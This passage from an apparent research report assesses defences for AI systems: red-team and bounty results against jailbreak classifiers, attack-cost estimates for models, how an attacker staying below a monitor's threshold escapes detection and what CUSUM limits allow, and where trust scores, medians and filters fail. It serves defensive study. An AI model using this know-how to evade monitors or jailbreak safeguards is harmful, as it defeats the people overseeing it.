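The strongest evidence for guardrails comes from Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes tests in which the company's researchers paid people to attack four successive designs. Each attacker tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

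| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final design, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The amount of computation is measured relative to the earlier design. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

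Some of the final design's improvement over the earlier one could be luck. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Chance could also easily explain the final design's lead over the two-classifier version. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the final design needs less than a twentieth as much as the earlier one.

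More determined attackers have also done better than the paid testers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

Public contests bring in more people for less time. In a week-long challenge in February 2025, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a model protected by Anthropic's first classifiers. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a more restricted programme at Anthropic, which pays up to $35,000 but admits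 only experienced people, by application or invitation, and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement. If participants in such a programme find nothing, outsiders can't easily tell how hard they tried.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compares four models by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. None of its attacks, at an estimated cost of up to $14,000, produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300. A company could judge its own defences in the same way, by comparing the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. For example, a cost of $14,000 would deter a supplier hoping for an extra $5,000 in profit, but not one hoping for $500,000.

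These prices and hours don't apply to the supplier's attack, which is much less recognisable. Tests of agents may be closer to that attack. Gray Swan has relaunched its public contest with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### The worst harm without an alarm

Recall is no help in judging a monitor against an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays below it, because recall is then zero by definition. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring the harm instead:

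1. Choose the quantity that the attacker wants to change, such as the acidity of water in a treatment plant.
2. Run the monitor on normal data and record the average time between false alarms at each threshold.
3. For each threshold, find the attack that changes the quantity most per unit of time without causing an alarm.
4. Plot the harm against the time between false alarms. If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the one that allows less harm is better.

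Lowering the threshold forces the attacker to be gentler but causes more false alarms. The plot shows how much protection the defender gains by accepting those extra alarms. The covert attacker studied by Ramtin and colleagues is eventually caught, but this attacker never is.

Urbina and colleagues tried the measure on a room-sized water treatment plant. A monitor with memory caught every ordinary attack on the water's acidity. But an attacker who knew that monitor could make the water acidic enough to damage the plant in less than three minutes without triggering an alarm. A more accurate model of the plant's chemistry increased the time the attacker needed to more than five minutes.

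In a second test, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. A monitor without memory could prevent the overflow only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average, or about eight a day.

For the scoring team, the quantity to monitor is the weekly change in the supplier's average score. If each agent's reported change varies by 2 points and the agents' errors are independent, the change in the average varies by about 0.63 points. A monitor without memory raises an alarm only when one week's rise exceeds its threshold, so the attacker can gain just under the threshold every week. CUSUM subtracts an allowance of 0.16 points from each week's rise and adds the rest to a running total. The attacker can push that total up to the alarm limit once, but after that can gain only 0.16 points a week without raising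 an alarm.

| Average time between false alarms for one supplier | False alarms for 50 suppliers | Most the attacker can gain in ten weeks, no memory | Most the attacker can gain in ten weeks, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 5 every two weeks | 10.4 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 weeks | 1 every two weeks | 14.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 500 weeks | 1 every ten weeks | 18.2 points | 6.2 points |

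The supplier needs 4 points. To keep it below that for ten weeks, the company would have to accept about one false alarm every ten days across its 50 suppliers, which one employee could probably investigate. Without memory, no threshold in the table keeps the supplier below 4 points for that long.

The calculation assumes an attacker who can set the average exactly, but a real supplier can't cancel the agents' random variation, so it would have to leave a margin. Other assumptions favour the company. If the agents' errors had a correlation of just 0.05, all the limits would rise by about 20%. Genuine good news about suppliers would also cause alarms that the table doesn't include. The limit grows with time, so the CUSUM that allows 4.4 points in ten weeks would allow 11 in a year.

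The company could also measure harm in money. The spending cap that limited its loss to $500 a month would then appear on the plot as a horizontal line, because the limit is the same at every threshold. Urbina and colleagues similarly found that a plant can limit the harm from hidden attacks through how it controls its machinery, as well as through how it detects attacks.

### What each defence depends on

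A guarantee still holds after disclosure if it depends on something the attacker can't change even with full knowledge of the design. The table applies this test to the main types of defence.

| Defence | Main assumption | Does a guarantee survive disclosure? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for single messages | Attacks look different from harmless text | There is none to begin with | Nasr and colleagues defeated most of those they tested; the final design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* held up much better |
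| Buffers of past messages | Some pieces look suspicious, and the monitor can link them | There is none to begin with | 19 of 26 reworded attacks caught; similar defences for images failed in tests by Feng and colleagues |
| CUSUM | The monitor can measure the push and knows what is normal | Yes, as a limit on hidden gains | Water plant tests by Urbina and colleagues |
| Trust scores from warm-up questions | Past answers predict later ones | No | An attacker who recognised the questions succeeded 46% to 95% of the time |
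| Influence Limiter | The true outcome becomes known | Yes | Mathematical proof |
| Trust based on links or payments | Honest links or payments are costly to get | Yes, while they stay costly | Proofs, and attack costs calculated from real payments |
| Median | Hostile agents are a minority | Yes, but the bias can return every round | Mathematical proof |
| Centred clipping | The same agents stay hostile, and they are at most 10% of the total | Yes, within that limit | Proof; a tailored attack still cut accuracy by up to 33% in image recognition |
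| Detectors that compare agents | Attackers differ from honest agents | Usually no | Good results on some attacks, many false alarms on others |
| Separating instructions from data | The system labels every source correctly | Yes for hidden instructions, no for biased facts | No successes in 949 attack cases on each of five models |
| Spending caps and random audits | Agents can't change the cap, and auditors have independent records | Yes, if nobody can predict which decisions face an audit | Arithmetic |

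Some of these assumptions can fail while the team is working. Yang and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on the share of hostile agents is of little use unless the system controls who counts as a member. Suppose two of a team's ten agents are hostile, and each creates three more hostile agents that can vote. Eight of the 16 agents are now hostile, so the median no longer protects the team.

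### How long the tests lasted

Some of the longer tests on teams of language-model agents have evaluated trust scores. The MiniRep experiments ran for 100 tasks, and in some experiments the attackers behaved well for the first 30 tasks. Abedini and colleagues used 200 questions, but the agents discussed each one separately, for ten rounds. The control chart by Helm and colleagues was tested on an agent that took 800 steps to turn hostile, and it mostly failed to detect the change. Tests of detectors that use the message graph have been much shorter, such as the three rounds of discussion used for G-Safeguard.

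The evidence for most other defences comes from different settings. Researchers tested CUSUM on industrial equipment and simulated robots, centred clipping on computers training a shared model, payment-based trust on transaction records, and the buffer on synthetic logs from single agents. They tested Multi-CaMeL, which separates instructions from data, on agent teams, but only on individual tasks, not over weeks of shared work. The arithmetic behind caps and audits is simple, so a long test would mainly show whether staff keep enforcing them.

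Yang and colleagues say there is little direct evidence on steering agents through their peers and shared memory. They also found much less research on recovery than on how attacks spread, even though false notes and delegated permissions can remain in a team after the attacker has gone.
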